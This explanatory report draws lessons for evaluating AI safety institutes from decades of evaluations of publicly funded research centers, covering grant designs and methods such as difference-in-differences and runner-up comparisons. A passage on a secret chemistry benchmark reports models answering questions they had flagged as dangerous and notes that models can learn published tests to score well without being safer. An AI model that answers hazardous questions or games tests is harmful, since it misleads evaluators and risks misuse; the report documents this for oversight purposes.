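# What evaluations of publicly funded research centers suggest about building effective AI safety institutes

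## Research centers and AI safety institutes

A research center grant is a large, multi-year award of public money to a group of researchers who work on a shared theme under one management. An AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI systems, researches their risks, or funds such research. Governments have made research center grants for forty years and have often paid for studies of their effects. Evaluators have followed some research centers for a decade, which is not yet possible for AI safety institutes because the first ones date from late 2023. The older programs therefore provide the closest evidence on practical questions such as how much money to put in one place, how closely to involve companies, and how to keep good staff. How relevant that evidence is varies by question, depending on what the two kinds of institution have in common.

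### What a center grant buys

Most academic research runs on project grants. One or a few researchers propose a question, other scientists review the proposal, and the funder pays for a few years of work and expects publications at the end. The ERC Association's *NSF Program Management*, a history of the American Engineering Research Centers, describes this as the established culture of the US National Science Foundation (NSF) in the early 1980s. Researchers submitted proposals on their own initiative, and the foundation relied on publication to control quality afterwards. Project grants seldom pay for a technician shared by several groups, or for someone to keep those groups working on the same problem.

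In *Excellence and growth dynamics*, a study of centers in four Nordic countries, Langfeldt, Benner and colleagues (2015) place center grants between two older forms of funding. Like core funding, which pays for running an institution as a whole, a center grant is flexible, and the center's leaders may spend it on research, equipment, recruitment or training young researchers. Like project money, it is awarded through open competition and ends on a set date. Most of the eight schemes they describe fund centers for five to ten years, and ten years is the most common term where the aims are purely scientific. The length of a grant matters as well as its size, because a group leader with ten years of funding can hire a doctoral student, supervise the whole thesis and follow up its findings, while a three-year grant may run out before the student finishes.

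Funding for a research center also pays for its management, and it comes with obligations. The NSF adapted the cooperative agreement for its engineering centers. This type of award combines features of a grant and a contract, setting performance expectations but leaving researchers free to decide how they do the research. Each center had to maintain a long-range research plan, an industrial advisory board, specified management posts and a database of its activities, and a team of reviewers from universities and industry visited every year. This gave the foundation leverage while a center was operating. When one center in the class of 1987 seemed to have ignored the goals in its own proposal, the foundation paid out half of the next year's money and held back the rest until the research plan changed.

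A center usually has more resources than its center grant provides. The host university contributes staff and space, companies may pay to take part, and the center's researchers continue to win project grants. In Norway's main scheme, the center grant supplied on average only 20 percent of a center's income, according to an earlier evaluation that Langfeldt and colleagues cite. Much of the difficulty in evaluating these programs comes from separating what the center grant produces from the center's total output.

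### The programs behind most of the evidence

The US Engineering Research Centers program began in 1985 with six centers. Congress and the White House wanted academic engineering to do more for American industry, so each center had to bring several disciplines together to work on a long-range technological system, involve students in that work, and win funding from companies. A center receives roughly $2–5 million a year. Centers were funded for eleven years at first and later for ten. Over the ten-year term, funding rises for eight years and tapers over the last two so that the center can prepare to support itself.

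Germany's Clusters of Excellence date from 2006, when the federal and state governments started a competition to make the country's university research more visible internationally. A cluster brings together several departments, and often nearby institutes outside the university, to work on one theme. Early awards averaged about €6.5 million a year for five years. Under the current rules, a cluster gets €3–10 million a year for seven years and may compete for seven more.

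France created its LabEx clusters (*laboratoires d'excellence*) under a national investment program that began in 2010. The government chose 171 of them in 2011 and 2012 to let existing laboratories pursue a common scientific project, recruit internationally and link their research to teaching. A typical LabEx received about €1 million a year for eight to ten years, much less than a German cluster gets. The money went mostly to laboratories whose permanent staff the state already paid.

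The Nordic centers of excellence belong to several national schemes. Denmark's started in 1993, Finland's in 1995, Norway's in 2003 and Sweden's Linnaeus program in 2006. All four support basic research on themes the researchers choose, for ten years (six in Finland), and in 2010 they paid about €0.5–1.4 million per center per year. Each country also set up a scheme with industrial or social aims. Most of these schemes pay similar amounts, but Finland's Strategic Centres for Science, Technology and Innovation averaged €16.5 million a year each.

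Unlike the centers described above, Germany's Fraunhofer institutes are permanent. The Fraunhofer Society, founded in 1949, runs about 75 applied research institutes that aim to produce work companies will use. Public core funding covers roughly 30 percent of the research budget. The institutes must earn the rest from company contracts and competitive public projects, so they have no award or term in the usual sense.

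Canada's three national AI institutes are Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto. In 2017 they became central to a C$125 million federal strategy to attract, train and keep AI researchers, led by the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR). A second phase added the task of moving research into business. According to the Government of Canada's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, each institute could receive up to C$20 million for that task over the five years to 2026, and the government later added C$24 million over three years.

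The Alan Turing Institute in London opened in 2015 as the UK's national institute for data science and added AI to its remit in 2017. Five universities and a public research council founded it as a hub that would draw on researchers employed elsewhere. The government committed £42 million for the first five years, and in 2024 the research council awarded another £100 million over five years. Of these programs, only the Turing and the Canadian institutes have AI as their main subject.

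### What an AI safety institute does

The UK created the first AI safety institute. A government taskforce on frontier AI, which started work in spring 2023, became the AI Safety Institute that November and was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, merged that department with the business department (Civil Service World, *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS*, 2026). The institute's website still lists it as part of the old department, so it is unclear which department it formally belongs to in late 2026.

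The US government announced its own AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency of the Department of Commerce. The institute is still part of NIST but has been renamed twice. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and, after a 2026 presidential order on renaming AI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) describes the order. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, also abbreviated CAISI, opened in November 2024 within Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the federal industry department, and has kept its name. Because the two organizations shared an abbreviation until the latest American renaming, documents from 2025 and early 2026 are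 easy to misread. In all, ten countries besides the UK have set up similar organizations, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) identified three core functions in the early institutes: research, standards and international coordination. All three involve testing, which specialists call evaluation. Testers try to establish what a model can do in areas such as hacking, biology or chemistry, and how well its safeguards hold. Ideally they test before release, which requires the cooperation of a frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable models. The American center has signed agreements for such testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With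 Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

One of the American center's tests is DualChem, which it developed with the company Scale AI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 chemistry questions that experts selected because the answers could be used for good or harm. The questions stay secret because models can learn a published test and then score well on it without being any safer. Scale tested about 30 models. They answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about two thirds. In most cases, the models also answered questions that they had themselves flagged as possibly dangerous, and the researchers found no sign that models refused more often when the risk was high and the benefit low. Such results are useful to regulators and to the models' developers, but they are also research, and testing is hard to separate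 from research throughout this field.

The British institute focuses most on research. It reports more than 100 technical staff, who test models and work on safeguards and alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. It has published a large experimental study in the journal *Science* on how AI models persuade people, and it gives grants to outside researchers. Canada's institute also funds outside work, through CIFAR. The American center has a more commercial role. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and says it also helps companies write voluntary standards. In late 2026 the center was taking public comments on draft guidance for measuring "uplift", the extra help a model gives someone attempting a task.

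### What it usually cannot do

The British and American institutes have no power to make a company hand over a model or to stop the model's release. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on weaknesses in AI governance, notes that the British institute cannot demand information or require changes to a model, and that companies may withdraw their cooperation at any time. The exception among the early bodies is the European Union's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act. *The global AI safety institute network, explained* (2024), a comparison by the Brussels think tank CFG, treats the office as an outlier for this reason and doubts that one body can easily both enforce the law against companies and win their trust.

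That doubt has some basis. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, credits the British institute with more access to unreleased models than any other independent body has achieved, and the institute gained that access through cooperation. But voluntary access is weakest when a company has the most to hide. In *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which oversees the merged business department, praised the institute but observed that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. The committee asked for legal powers on each. In early December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for compulsory independent testing. He argued that Britain might lose access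 to technology developed in other countries if it legislated alone, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

In the United States, the question was at an earlier stage. In June 2026, a House committee advanced a bill to write the center into law and authorize its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). In September, a Senate bill that would let the government block unsafe models was still a draft (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

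### Limits of the comparison

A safety institute operates day to day much like a research center. Both bring specialists together under one management, share equipment that no single team could justify (computing power, in the institute's case), and depend on hiring people who have other offers. Evidence about these features should apply reasonably well to safety institutes, but four differences limit how far the other evidence applies.

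A safety institute studies companies far richer than itself. CFG ranked the British institute as the best funded of the early ones, but its budget is still tiny compared with what a frontier developer spends on computing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that it hires well despite paying less than the private sector. The larger problem is that the companies own the systems the institute studies. Firms pay to join an Engineering Research Center for access to its research, whereas a safety institute has to ask firms for access. Because the findings about industry partnerships come from centers in the stronger position, anyone applying them to a safety institute should expect greater risks to its independence.

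The field also changes within months. The AI Security Institute measured how far the leading open-weight models (which anyone can download) trail the best closed ones at hacking. The lag was six to ten months through most of 2025, and four to seven months for recent models. After the NSF added a preliminary round to its competition for new engineering centers, the process could take two years from announcement to award. A research plan written at the start of such a process would be out of date before the first hire. This is an argument against fixed ten-year agendas for safety institutes, though not necessarily against ten years of secure salaries. The center programs mostly provided the two together.

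The work of a safety institute is also harder to measure. Research centers produce papers, patents, graduates and sometimes companies, all of which an evaluator can count, but a safety institute's main product may be the harm it prevents. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the British institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. An evaluator can count those too, but their value depends on whether the developer would have found them anyway and what an attacker would have done with them, and no database records either. Some of the most valuable findings may also be ones the institute should not publish, so a count of papers could badly understate its work.

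Finally, there are dozens of research centers, and they win their funding in open competitions. An evaluator can therefore follow both the winners and the rejected applicants, some of which were nearly as good. Governments created their safety institutes without such competitions. Britain, for example, has one institute and no rejected applicants to compare it with.

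## How evaluators estimate what a center added

Rejected applicants matter because reviewers rank applicants largely on past work, so center grants go to researchers who are already doing well. These researchers would have produced much of their later good work without the grant. Anyone who compares them with other researchers afterwards will credit the grant with differences that existed before it, an error called selection bias. In Germany, most of the universities that won money in the competition behind the Clusters of Excellence already held leading or average positions in highly cited research, according to a study quoted in *Field size as a predictor of "excellence"* (2025).

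Evaluators want to know a grant's additionality, meaning what would not have happened without the funding. Nobody can observe what the same researchers would have done without the grant, so evaluators have to estimate it. The methods below differ mainly in how they make that estimate.

The difficulty is well documented for the US Science and Technology Centers. The NSF set up the program in 1987 to support long-term basic research in universities, chose 25 centers in two competitions, and by 1996 was spending about $60 million a year on them. When the first centers neared the end of their funding, the NSF had to decide whether to continue the program. It hired Abt Associates to collect data and asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, to interpret them. The Academies' review, *An Assessment of the National Science Foundation's Science and Technology Centers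 Program* (1996), criticizes Abt's methods at length.

### Reports and surveys by the centers

The cheapest evaluations rely on annual reports, lists of achievements and questionnaires. These can reveal things that no database holds, such as why companies take part. For *Engineering Research Centers* (1988), GAO, Congress's audit office, asked the centers' industrial sponsors what they hoped to gain. They expected to recruit better staff and improve the staff they had, but not to gain patents or products.

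The method is much weaker as a measure of additionality, because it depends on respondents knowing what the grant changed and saying so frankly. Abt surveyed eight groups, including the centers' researchers, administrators, graduates and advisory board chairs. It also surveyed industrial and educational partners, but each center chose which ones. Abt expected respondents to "put their best foot forward" and argued that neutral opinion did not exist, since anyone who knows a center well is either a collaborator or a competitor.

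The National Academies panel rejected this argument because it would also invalidate the peer review that had selected the centers. The panel compared Abt's report to a legal brief. In its preface, the panel pointed out that Abt could have asked the outside scientists who regularly inspected the centers for the NSF. Abt also did not compare the researchers' claims with those scientists' written reports, although doing so would have exposed some exaggeration at little cost.

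### Expert panels

An expert panel brings in judgment from outside the centers. The National Academies panel had 13 members and met three times. Each member was mainly responsible for two centers and secondarily for two more, and read the inspectors' reports on them. The panel judged that most of the centers were doing outstanding research, and that most of the work needed a center to reach its full potential. SSTI's *NSF STCs Reviewed* summarizes the panel as concluding that most centers were producing research "that would not have been produced without the center structure".

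That is a claim about additionality, and the panel's main argument for it was that the problems were too complex for a single investigator. The argument is convincing for some centers, such as one in Antarctica that gave astronomers shared facilities too expensive to duplicate easily. But a problem that needs a team does not necessarily need a center grant, because several groups can combine their project grants or find another sponsor. The panel did not examine what rejected applicants went on to do. Its members acknowledged that their judgments were subjective and often lacked objective data. They also acknowledged that many of them ran centers themselves, though none in this program.

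Panels are better than paper counts at explaining why a center failed. *How Well Has the STC Program Been Managed and Evaluated?*, a chapter of the same review, describes a center whose director asked the NSF in the fourth year to phase out its support. The research depended on a superconducting magnet that the organization responsible for building it could not deliver. The panel blamed poor management by the center, the NSF or both. A count of papers would have shown a drop in output but not the reason.

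### Matched comparison groups

A comparison group helps show what might have happened without the grant, and it is more useful the more closely it resembles the funded group. Abt calculated that the centers' papers received 1.69 times as many citations as the average American academic paper, which the National Academies list among Abt's main findings. But if the grant competition selected strong researchers, their papers would be cited more than average even if the grants had no effect. The panel suggested comparing the researchers with their own earlier records or with similar researchers outside the centers.

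Abt had argued that because the centers were chosen for their unique characteristics, nobody could find a proper comparison group for them afterwards. The panel replied that other NSF evaluations were already constructing such groups. Later evaluators, including Abt, did so too. *Faculty publication productivity, collaboration, and grants velocity* uses CVs to compare scientists inside and outside a set of multidisciplinary centers. The technical volume of Abt Associates' *Evaluation of NSF’s PIRE program* (2015), on grants for international research, opens with a chapter on constructing a comparison group.

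Matching makes the comparison more precise. Heyard and Hottenrott (2020), in *The Value of Research Funding for Knowledge Creation and Dissemination*, studied more than 20,000 applications for Swiss project grants. They estimated each applicant's chance of winning from personal and institutional characteristics, then paired each winner with a refused applicant who had a similar chance and similar reviewer scores. Over the next three years, winners published about one more article a year than their matches.

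Matching assumes that researchers who look alike in the data are also alike in ways the data do not record. It fails if, for example, reviewers favored a team because they had heard about a promising unpublished result. Matching on the reviewers' scores reduces this problem, since the scores partly reflect such impressions. Centers are harder to match than individual researchers because there are far fewer of them and each combines many people, departments and partners.

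### Difference-in-differences

Evaluators don't need to find groups at the same level if they compare changes instead. A difference-in-differences estimate is the change in the funded group minus the change in a comparison group over the same period. This removes permanent differences between the groups, such as one group's better laboratories, and trends that affect everyone, such as growth in the number of journals.

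A simple before-and-after comparison does not adjust for those trends. Bornmann (2016), in *Is the promotion of research reflected in bibliometric data?*, compared networks of co-authors on highly cited German papers in 2003–2005 and 2009–2011, before and after the first Clusters of Excellence began. That design cannot separate the effect of the clusters from the effects of other changes in German science over those years.

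An invented example shows how much the comparison group matters. Suppose a funder awards several center grants, and an evaluator compares the winners with runners-up who came close to winning and with average groups that never applied. For each set, the evaluator calculates the average number of highly cited papers per group per year before and after the awards.

| Groups (invented figures) | Before | After | Change | Winners' change minus this group's |
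|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center winners | 20 | 32 | +12 | – |
| Runners-up | 18 | 25 | +7 | 5 |
| Average groups | 6 | 8 | +2 | 10 |

The winners gained 12 papers, and the average groups gained 2. If the winners would also have gained 2 without the grant, the grant added 10. Economists call this assumption parallel trends, and it is doubtful here. The winners' output might instead have grown by the same percentage as the average groups' output, which rose by a third. It would then have reached almost 27 papers without the grant, and the grant would account for only about 5 of the 12 extra papers.

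Evaluators can test the assumption by checking whether the groups followed parallel trends for years before the award. They can also run a placebo test, analyzing the data as if the grant had arrived several years earlier, when it should show no effect. Finally, they can examine papers on subjects the center did not study. If those papers increased as much as papers on the center's subjects, something other than the grant was probably responsible.

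### Synthetic controls

When no single unfunded group closely resembles a center, an evaluator can compare the center with a synthetic control, which is a weighted average of several unfunded groups. The evaluator chooses the weights so that the average follows the center's output in the years before the grant. In the invented example, a center with 20 papers a year could be matched by giving a weight of 60 percent to a group with 24 papers a year and 40 percent to a group with 14. The evaluator then measures the gap between the center's output and this average after the award.

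The method needs many years of data from before the grant. It assumes that the weighted combination of comparison groups would have continued to match the center if the center had received no grant. With few years or few groups, the weights may fit chance fluctuations. The method also fails if the center already outperformed every possible comparison group, because a weighted average cannot exceed its highest member.

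Synthetic difference-in-differences, a newer variant, partly avoids this last problem because the combined group only has to move in parallel with the center. *Clusters of Excellence and Science Spillovers to Industry* (Hottenrott, Schaper and Schwierzy, 2026) applied it to German clusters in three regions, with sixteen other regions for comparison. The comparison regions all had smaller center grants, so the study estimates what a cluster adds beyond such a grant.

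### Runner-up comparison

A runner-up comparison measures funded applicants against those who narrowly missed funding. Like the winners, the runners-up had strong records, wanted to run a center, and had prepared a detailed plan that reviewers liked. Near the cutoff, the decision may depend on the size of the budget or one reviewer's enthusiasm. The closer the decision is to chance, the more the later difference between the groups reflects the effect of the grant.

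In the invented example, the runners-up gained 7 papers, so the estimated effect is 5. This is the most credible of the three figures because the groups started at similar levels, 20 and 18, and had gone through the same selection process. It also depends less on how the evaluator measures growth. The estimate would be about 4 if the evaluator assumed that, without the center, the winners would have grown by the same percentage as the runners-up rather than by the same number of papers.

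This estimate could still be wrong because runners-up often find other money. If other grants produced 3 of their 7 extra papers, the runners-up would have gained only 4 without those grants, and the winners' advantage would have been 8 instead of 5. The relevant figure depends on the question. A government deciding whether to keep the program may want 5, since refused teams will go on looking for other sponsors. Someone who wants to know what a center achieves compared with no replacement funding would use 8.

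Winners may also recruit scientists from the runners-up. Suppose two of the winners' extra papers came from such recruits, who would have written the same papers had they stayed. Without those moves, the winners would have gained 10 papers and the runners-up 9, a difference of 1. The original comparison counted each of the two papers twice, as a gain for the winners and a loss for the runners-up. The estimate is also too high if reviewers correctly identified the teams that were about to improve anyway.

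Heyard and Hottenrott note that refused applicants may learn from writing a proposal and may pursue the idea without the grant. If they do, comparing them with winners still measures the benefit of winning, but not the benefit that all applicants got from applying.

Evaluators can compare funded centers with runners-up only if the funder turns some finalists down. The second round of Science and Technology Centers had 14 finalists and a budget of $15 million instead of the planned $25 million. According to Levitt's *NSF Responds*, the foundation decided to try to fund all 14, which left no refused finalists to study. In a later competition, NSF received 164 preliminary proposals, invited 38 full ones and visited 12 applicants. Only six centers started in 2005 and 2006, so about half of the 12 finalists could have served as a comparison group.

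### Three common traps

Companies that gain little from a center tend to leave, and centers that fail close, so a survey of those that remain will make the program look better than it was. SSTI reports that 80 percent of the firms involved with an Engineering Research Center for eight to ten years said it had made them more competitive. That group excludes firms that left sooner. According to NSF, the evaluation covered 26 centers, of which 19 were still active and seven had completed their full awards, so it left out any center that had lost its funding early. NSF's figure that 29 of 35 graduated centers support themselves also covers only centers that reached the end of their funding.

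**Asking beneficiaries whether the money mattered.** Even an honest beneficiary can only guess what would have happened without the grant. For a second review of the Science and Technology Centers, NSF's *Supporting Statement for Paperwork Reduction Submission* proposed asking former students what taking part had added to their education and careers. It planned simple descriptive statistics and no comparison group. The White House budget office (OMB) objected that 1,000 responses were too many for a survey of such "low utility". NSF's *Responses to OMB* (2010) cut the number to 500 and calculated a margin of error of 3.7 percentage points, which covers only the error from surveying a sample. Even if every former student had replied, the survey would not have shown how similar students fared elsewhere. A survey would be more informative if it asked about facts, such as jobs and publications,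 and put the same questions to students outside the centers.

**Papers that would have appeared anyway.** Because a center's researchers also hold other grants, a new center may get credit for work that was already under way. Hottenrott and colleagues cite an estimate that papers by the Clusters of Excellence account for about half of the growth in Germany's publication performance after 2007. But the universities behind the clusters they studied had all held earlier center grants on related subjects, and German universities often use such grants to prepare for a cluster. Some of the papers would probably have appeared without the clusters, with a different grant in the acknowledgments.

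A center's own count can have the same problem. Zharova, Tellinger-Rice and Härdle (2018), in *How to Measure the Performance of a Collaborative Research Center*, analyzed 771 discussion papers from a Berlin center that had supported their own work. Some of the center's money topped up the pay of researchers whose jobs were already funded from elsewhere, so the center had not paid for all the work behind those papers. The problem is worse when a center is a center mostly in name. Inspectors of one Science and Technology Center wondered whether it was a true center or 35 separate entities. The remedy is to count everything the same researchers publish before and after the award, whichever grant they acknowledge.

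### Using these methods for AI safety institutes

The stronger methods can work for the grants an institute makes. When the British and Canadian institutes award grants by competition, they have refused applicants as well as winners. An institute that keeps its reviewers' scores and follows both groups can later compare winners with runners-up at little cost. It would have to track other funding closely, because a refused team working on alignment may be able to get money from a company or a charity.

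The institute itself is much harder to evaluate. A synthetic control made from other countries would be unreliable because many of them have their own institutes and people everywhere use the same AI models. If a developer fixes a weakness that British testers found, users in the comparison countries benefit too, and the estimate misses that part of the effect.

For the institute as a whole, evaluators will therefore depend heavily on expert panels. Many of the people who best understand advanced AI work for companies the institute tests or receive its grants, so a panel would also need to hear from critics and rejected applicants. The panel would need to start early, too. The Academies' panel joined the evaluation too late to influence what Abt collected, and advised the NSF either to put one evaluator in charge of the whole design or to plan separate studies from the start.

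## Effects on the amount and quality of research

Most evaluators who have used these methods find that large research awards change what researchers publish, but they disagree about how. Some find that researchers publish more papers of about the usual quality. Others, who looked closely at a single subject, find a larger number of highly cited papers but no clear increase in the total number of papers. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what governments funded and what evaluators counted.

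These studies nearly always measure quality by citations. Evaluators rank all papers published worldwide in the same field and year by how often later papers cite them, then count how many of a center's papers reach the top 10 or top 5 percent. They rank within a field and year because medical papers attract many citations and older papers have had longer to collect them. A citation shows that another researcher found some reason to mention a paper, which is only loosely connected to whether the paper is right.

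### German clusters in 3D printing

Hottenrott and colleagues studied the Clusters of Excellence by looking at research on additive manufacturing, or 3D printing. The technology depends heavily on university science and companies often patent it, so an evaluator can trace an idea from a laboratory to an invention. Publication databases do not treat it as a separate field, so the researchers searched the abstracts of papers by authors in Germany for a long list of technical terms. They found 13,432 relevant articles from 1995 to 2013.

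Clusters working on related subjects started in Aachen and Hanover in 2006 and in Erlangen in 2007. Each received €6–8 million a year. The sixteen comparison regions had smaller grants, called Collaborative Research Centres, worth €2–4 million a year each. Four of those regions (Bremen, Darmstadt, Freiburg and Stuttgart) had reached the final round of the cluster competition and lost. Before the awards, the winning regions published about 26 articles a year on 3D printing and the four runners-up about 21. Both groups had roughly five articles a year in the top 10 percent.

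The table shows the change in the winning regions minus the change in each comparison group. The percentages are approximate conversions of the study's coefficients.

| Articles on 3D printing | Compared with all 16 regions | Compared with the 4 runners-up |
|---|---|---|
| Number of articles | +25% (not significant) | +22% (not significant) |
| Total citations to them | +49% (not significant) | +73% |
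| Articles in the top 10% | +67% | +123% |
| Articles in the top 5% | +95% | +48% (not significant) |

The increase in top-10-percent articles is the best-supported result, since it appears in both comparisons and is larger in the stricter one. A 67 percent increase takes an average region in the sample from about 4.4 such articles a year to 7.4. The near doubling of top-5-percent articles is less certain, because the estimate falls by half in the comparison with the runners-up and could be due to chance. Hottenrott and colleagues attribute this to the small sample, which is reasonable, but the claim about the very best papers still depends on the looser comparison.

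Two checks suggest that the clusters caused the increase. The number of highly cited papers on other subjects did not rise in the winning regions, and a placebo test that set the start of the clusters five years early found no effect.

Hottenrott and colleagues interpret the pattern as substitution, with highly cited papers replacing ordinary ones while the total stayed the same. The data are too thin to establish that, because three winning regions can suggest the direction of an effect but not its size. Given the margin of error in the main comparison, the number of articles could have fallen by a fifth or almost doubled, and the increase in top-10-percent articles could be anywhere from about 4 to more than 160 percent.

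Universities and public research institutes wrote the additional top papers. They co-wrote slightly fewer top-5-percent papers with firms, roughly one fewer every five years in an average region. This may be because public money made academics less dependent on companies.

Firms near the clusters did not clearly patent more, but they produced more highly cited patents. The yearly number of patents in the top 10 percent by citations rose by about 0.25 per 100,000 residents. Hottenrott and colleagues describe this as roughly a doubling over six years, but it is closer to a tripling relative to the sample average of 0.13, and somewhat more than a doubling relative to the runners-up. These proportions are large because the starting point was so low. In a county of half a million people, the increase is little more than one patent a year.

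Citations in patents are better evidence that firms used the clusters' research. After the awards, company patents' citations to top-5-percent articles from the winning regions increased more than the number of those articles did. The citations rose about sevenfold in patents from the same German state, fourfold in those from the rest of Germany, and two- to threefold in those from abroad. But even before the awards, company patents had cited articles from the winning regions about three times as often as articles from the comparison regions, so reviewers may have picked places where industry was already paying attention to the research.

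Other evidence on local firms is mixed. Hottenrott and colleagues cite a study of the French LabEx clusters that found more research and patenting by nearby firms. They also cite a survey-based German study that found gains only around Berlin and Munich, which each had more than three clusters.

### Awards to universities and departments

The Excellence Initiative, the competition that created the German clusters, also funded graduate schools and gave a few universities money for university-wide strategies. IdEx, a similar French program for whole universities, gave winning sites endowments averaging €800 million. The universities could spend only the annual return, about 3 percent.

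*Can Money Buy Scientific Leadership?* (Carayol and Maublanc, 2024) studied 11 French and 7 German universities that won such awards around 2012. Almost all the largest universities in the two countries had won, which left too few similar losers for comparison. The researchers therefore also looked abroad, and matched the winners with 83 European universities that had a similar number of papers, share of highly cited work and mix of subjects.

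Judging by the comparison, the winners published about 189 more articles a year from 2015 onward than they otherwise would have, an increase of 6.7 percent. Their top-10-percent articles increased by 25 a year, or 6 percent, which was not statistically significant. The additional papers were therefore about as good, on average, as the ones these universities were already publishing. About 155 of the 189 had co-authors in other countries, a kind of collaboration the programs aimed to encourage.

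Carayol and Maublanc also estimate that €1 million produced 22.5 additional articles, 3.7 of them in the top 10 percent, at a cost of less than €50,000 per article. An article in the news outlet Science|Business, *Universities that did not win excellence funding may have been neglected*, includes a warning that the estimate is very rough. The cost per article is probably so low because governments were already paying for most of the staff and laboratories behind the papers. A new institute would have to pay for those too.

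The programs did little to raise the winners' positions in international rankings. Compared with similar universities elsewhere in Europe, the winners roughly held their position, while French and German universities that won no award lost ground. Carayol and Maublanc suggest that the awards prevented a decline, and that the French and German governments may have neglected reforms that would have helped all their universities.

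*An analysis of the Excellence Initiative and its effects on the funded universities* (Schubert, Frietsch and Rothengatter, 2017) examined 104 German universities. At those with clusters, 11.7 percent of papers were in the top 10 percent by citation, compared with 9.3 percent at universities that won nothing. Most of that gap disappeared when the researchers compared each university with its own earlier record. Each additional cluster was associated with about 24 more papers a year, or about 3 percent of the average output of a university with clusters, but with no clear gain in citations. The researchers concluded that selection explained most of the difference between winners and losers.

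Times Higher Education's *German excellence strategy ‘harmed research quality’* describes another, more critical German analysis, by Civera and colleagues. It found that universities that won the competition published more between 2006 and 2013 but received considerably fewer citations per paper, after adjusting for factors such as a focus on medicine. Universities that lost narrowed the gap without receiving any of the money.

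Cantner, Grashof and colleagues (2023), in *When Excellence is not Excellent*, tested whether winners of Germany's Excellence Initiative produced more research from the same resources. They scored each German university by how far its output fell short of the most productive universities with similar resources. When they defined resources as academic staff and general spending, they found that the Initiative raised the winners' research productivity by 21.3 percent relative to similar universities. When they also counted outside grants, they found no significant effect, as one would expect if the winners produced more mainly because they had more money. The improvements were concentrated among universities with clusters or graduate schools and lasted only a few years.

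Starting in 2018, Italy gave five-year awards to 180 university departments, about the top quarter. The awards totaled €271 million a year, or about €1.5 million per department, according to the university ministry's list, *Finanziamenti assegnati agli Atenei dei 180 Dipartimenti vincitori 2018* (MUR, 2018). Each award was closer in size to a Nordic center grant than to a German cluster grant.

*Excellence funds, excellent outcomes?*, by Cattadori, Frattola and Lazzaro, compared the funded departments with applicants that were refused. According to Frattola's summary for the European University Institute (EUI), by 2023 the winners were publishing 12 percent more in total and 15 percent more journal articles. They had also gained about six faculty members each, or 8 percent, which explains much of the extra output. Output per person did not rise significantly overall. It rose substantially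 in science, engineering and the life sciences, especially in large departments, but not in the social sciences or humanities.

### Why the results differ

University-wide awards are spread across many departments, unlike cluster awards, which fund a single theme. German universities distributed much of their strategy money through internal competitions. Carayol and Maublanc conclude that money given to a whole university has more diluted effects. They contrast their results with those of an American program for individual scientists, whose effect on top-1-percent papers was 2.5 times its effect on papers in general.

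The two studies' results differ partly because Hottenrott and colleagues counted papers on the clusters' own subject, while Schubert and colleagues counted everything a university published. Three additional highly cited papers a year are easy to detect in a group that used to produce four or five, but they would raise the highly cited share by only about 0.4 percentage points in a university that publishes nearly 800 papers. Schubert and colleagues also estimated an increase of 0.4 points for each additional cluster, though they could not distinguish it from zero. The match is partly luck because the two studies count papers differently, but their results are more compatible than they first appear.

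Evaluators can also reach opposite conclusions from the same papers. Suppose a university publishes 100 papers a year, of which 12 are in the top 10 percent by citations. It then wins an award and publishes 20 more a year, of which 2 are in the top 10 percent. The number of highly cited papers has risen by 17 percent, to 14, but their share of the university's output has fallen from 12 percent to 11.7 percent. One evaluator could report more excellent research and another a fall in quality. Civera and colleagues used citations per paper, which falls whenever the additional papers are cited less on average than the existing ones. If the aim is to produce important findings, the number of highly cited papers is more relevant than the average.

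The effects also vary by field. The Italian gains per person appeared only in subjects that rely on laboratories and equipment, and Bornmann's before-and-after study of the German clusters found changes only in the natural sciences. A study that pools all subjects will therefore average gains in some fields with no change in others. Hottenrott and colleagues chose a technology with close links between universities and industry, where a cluster was unusually likely to show results.

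Finally, some studies covered too few years after the awards to detect much. Carayol and Maublanc found no significant effect until 2015, three years after the awards they examined. Schubert and colleagues used publication data that ended in 2014, only two years after the last round of German awards. Citations take even longer to accumulate, and Hottenrott and colleagues counted eight years of them for each article.

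### How a center could improve research

These estimates provide little evidence about why a center would do better than the same researchers working on separate projects. Tomas Hellström's qualitative study of Swedish centers suggests that recruitment, shared data and equipment, collaboration, and freedom to take risks help. The statistical studies provide some support for the first two factors but less evidence about the others.

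The most direct evidence is on recruitment. *Beyond the badge of honour* (Rizzo and Ramaciotti, 2026) found that the Italian awards created new posts, which departments filled largely with people from outside. Second-tier departments gained more than first-tier ones, particularly in entry-level posts that could lead to a permanent job. New staff almost automatically increase a department's output, but they raise the quality of its research only if they are better than existing staff or improve their colleagues' work.

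The Italian ministry gave departments in science and technology extra money for infrastructure, and these were the fields in which publications per researcher later rose. Shared equipment could explain this pattern. Frattola also suggests that large departments benefited from having more talent in one place. The available figures are not enough to separate the two explanations.

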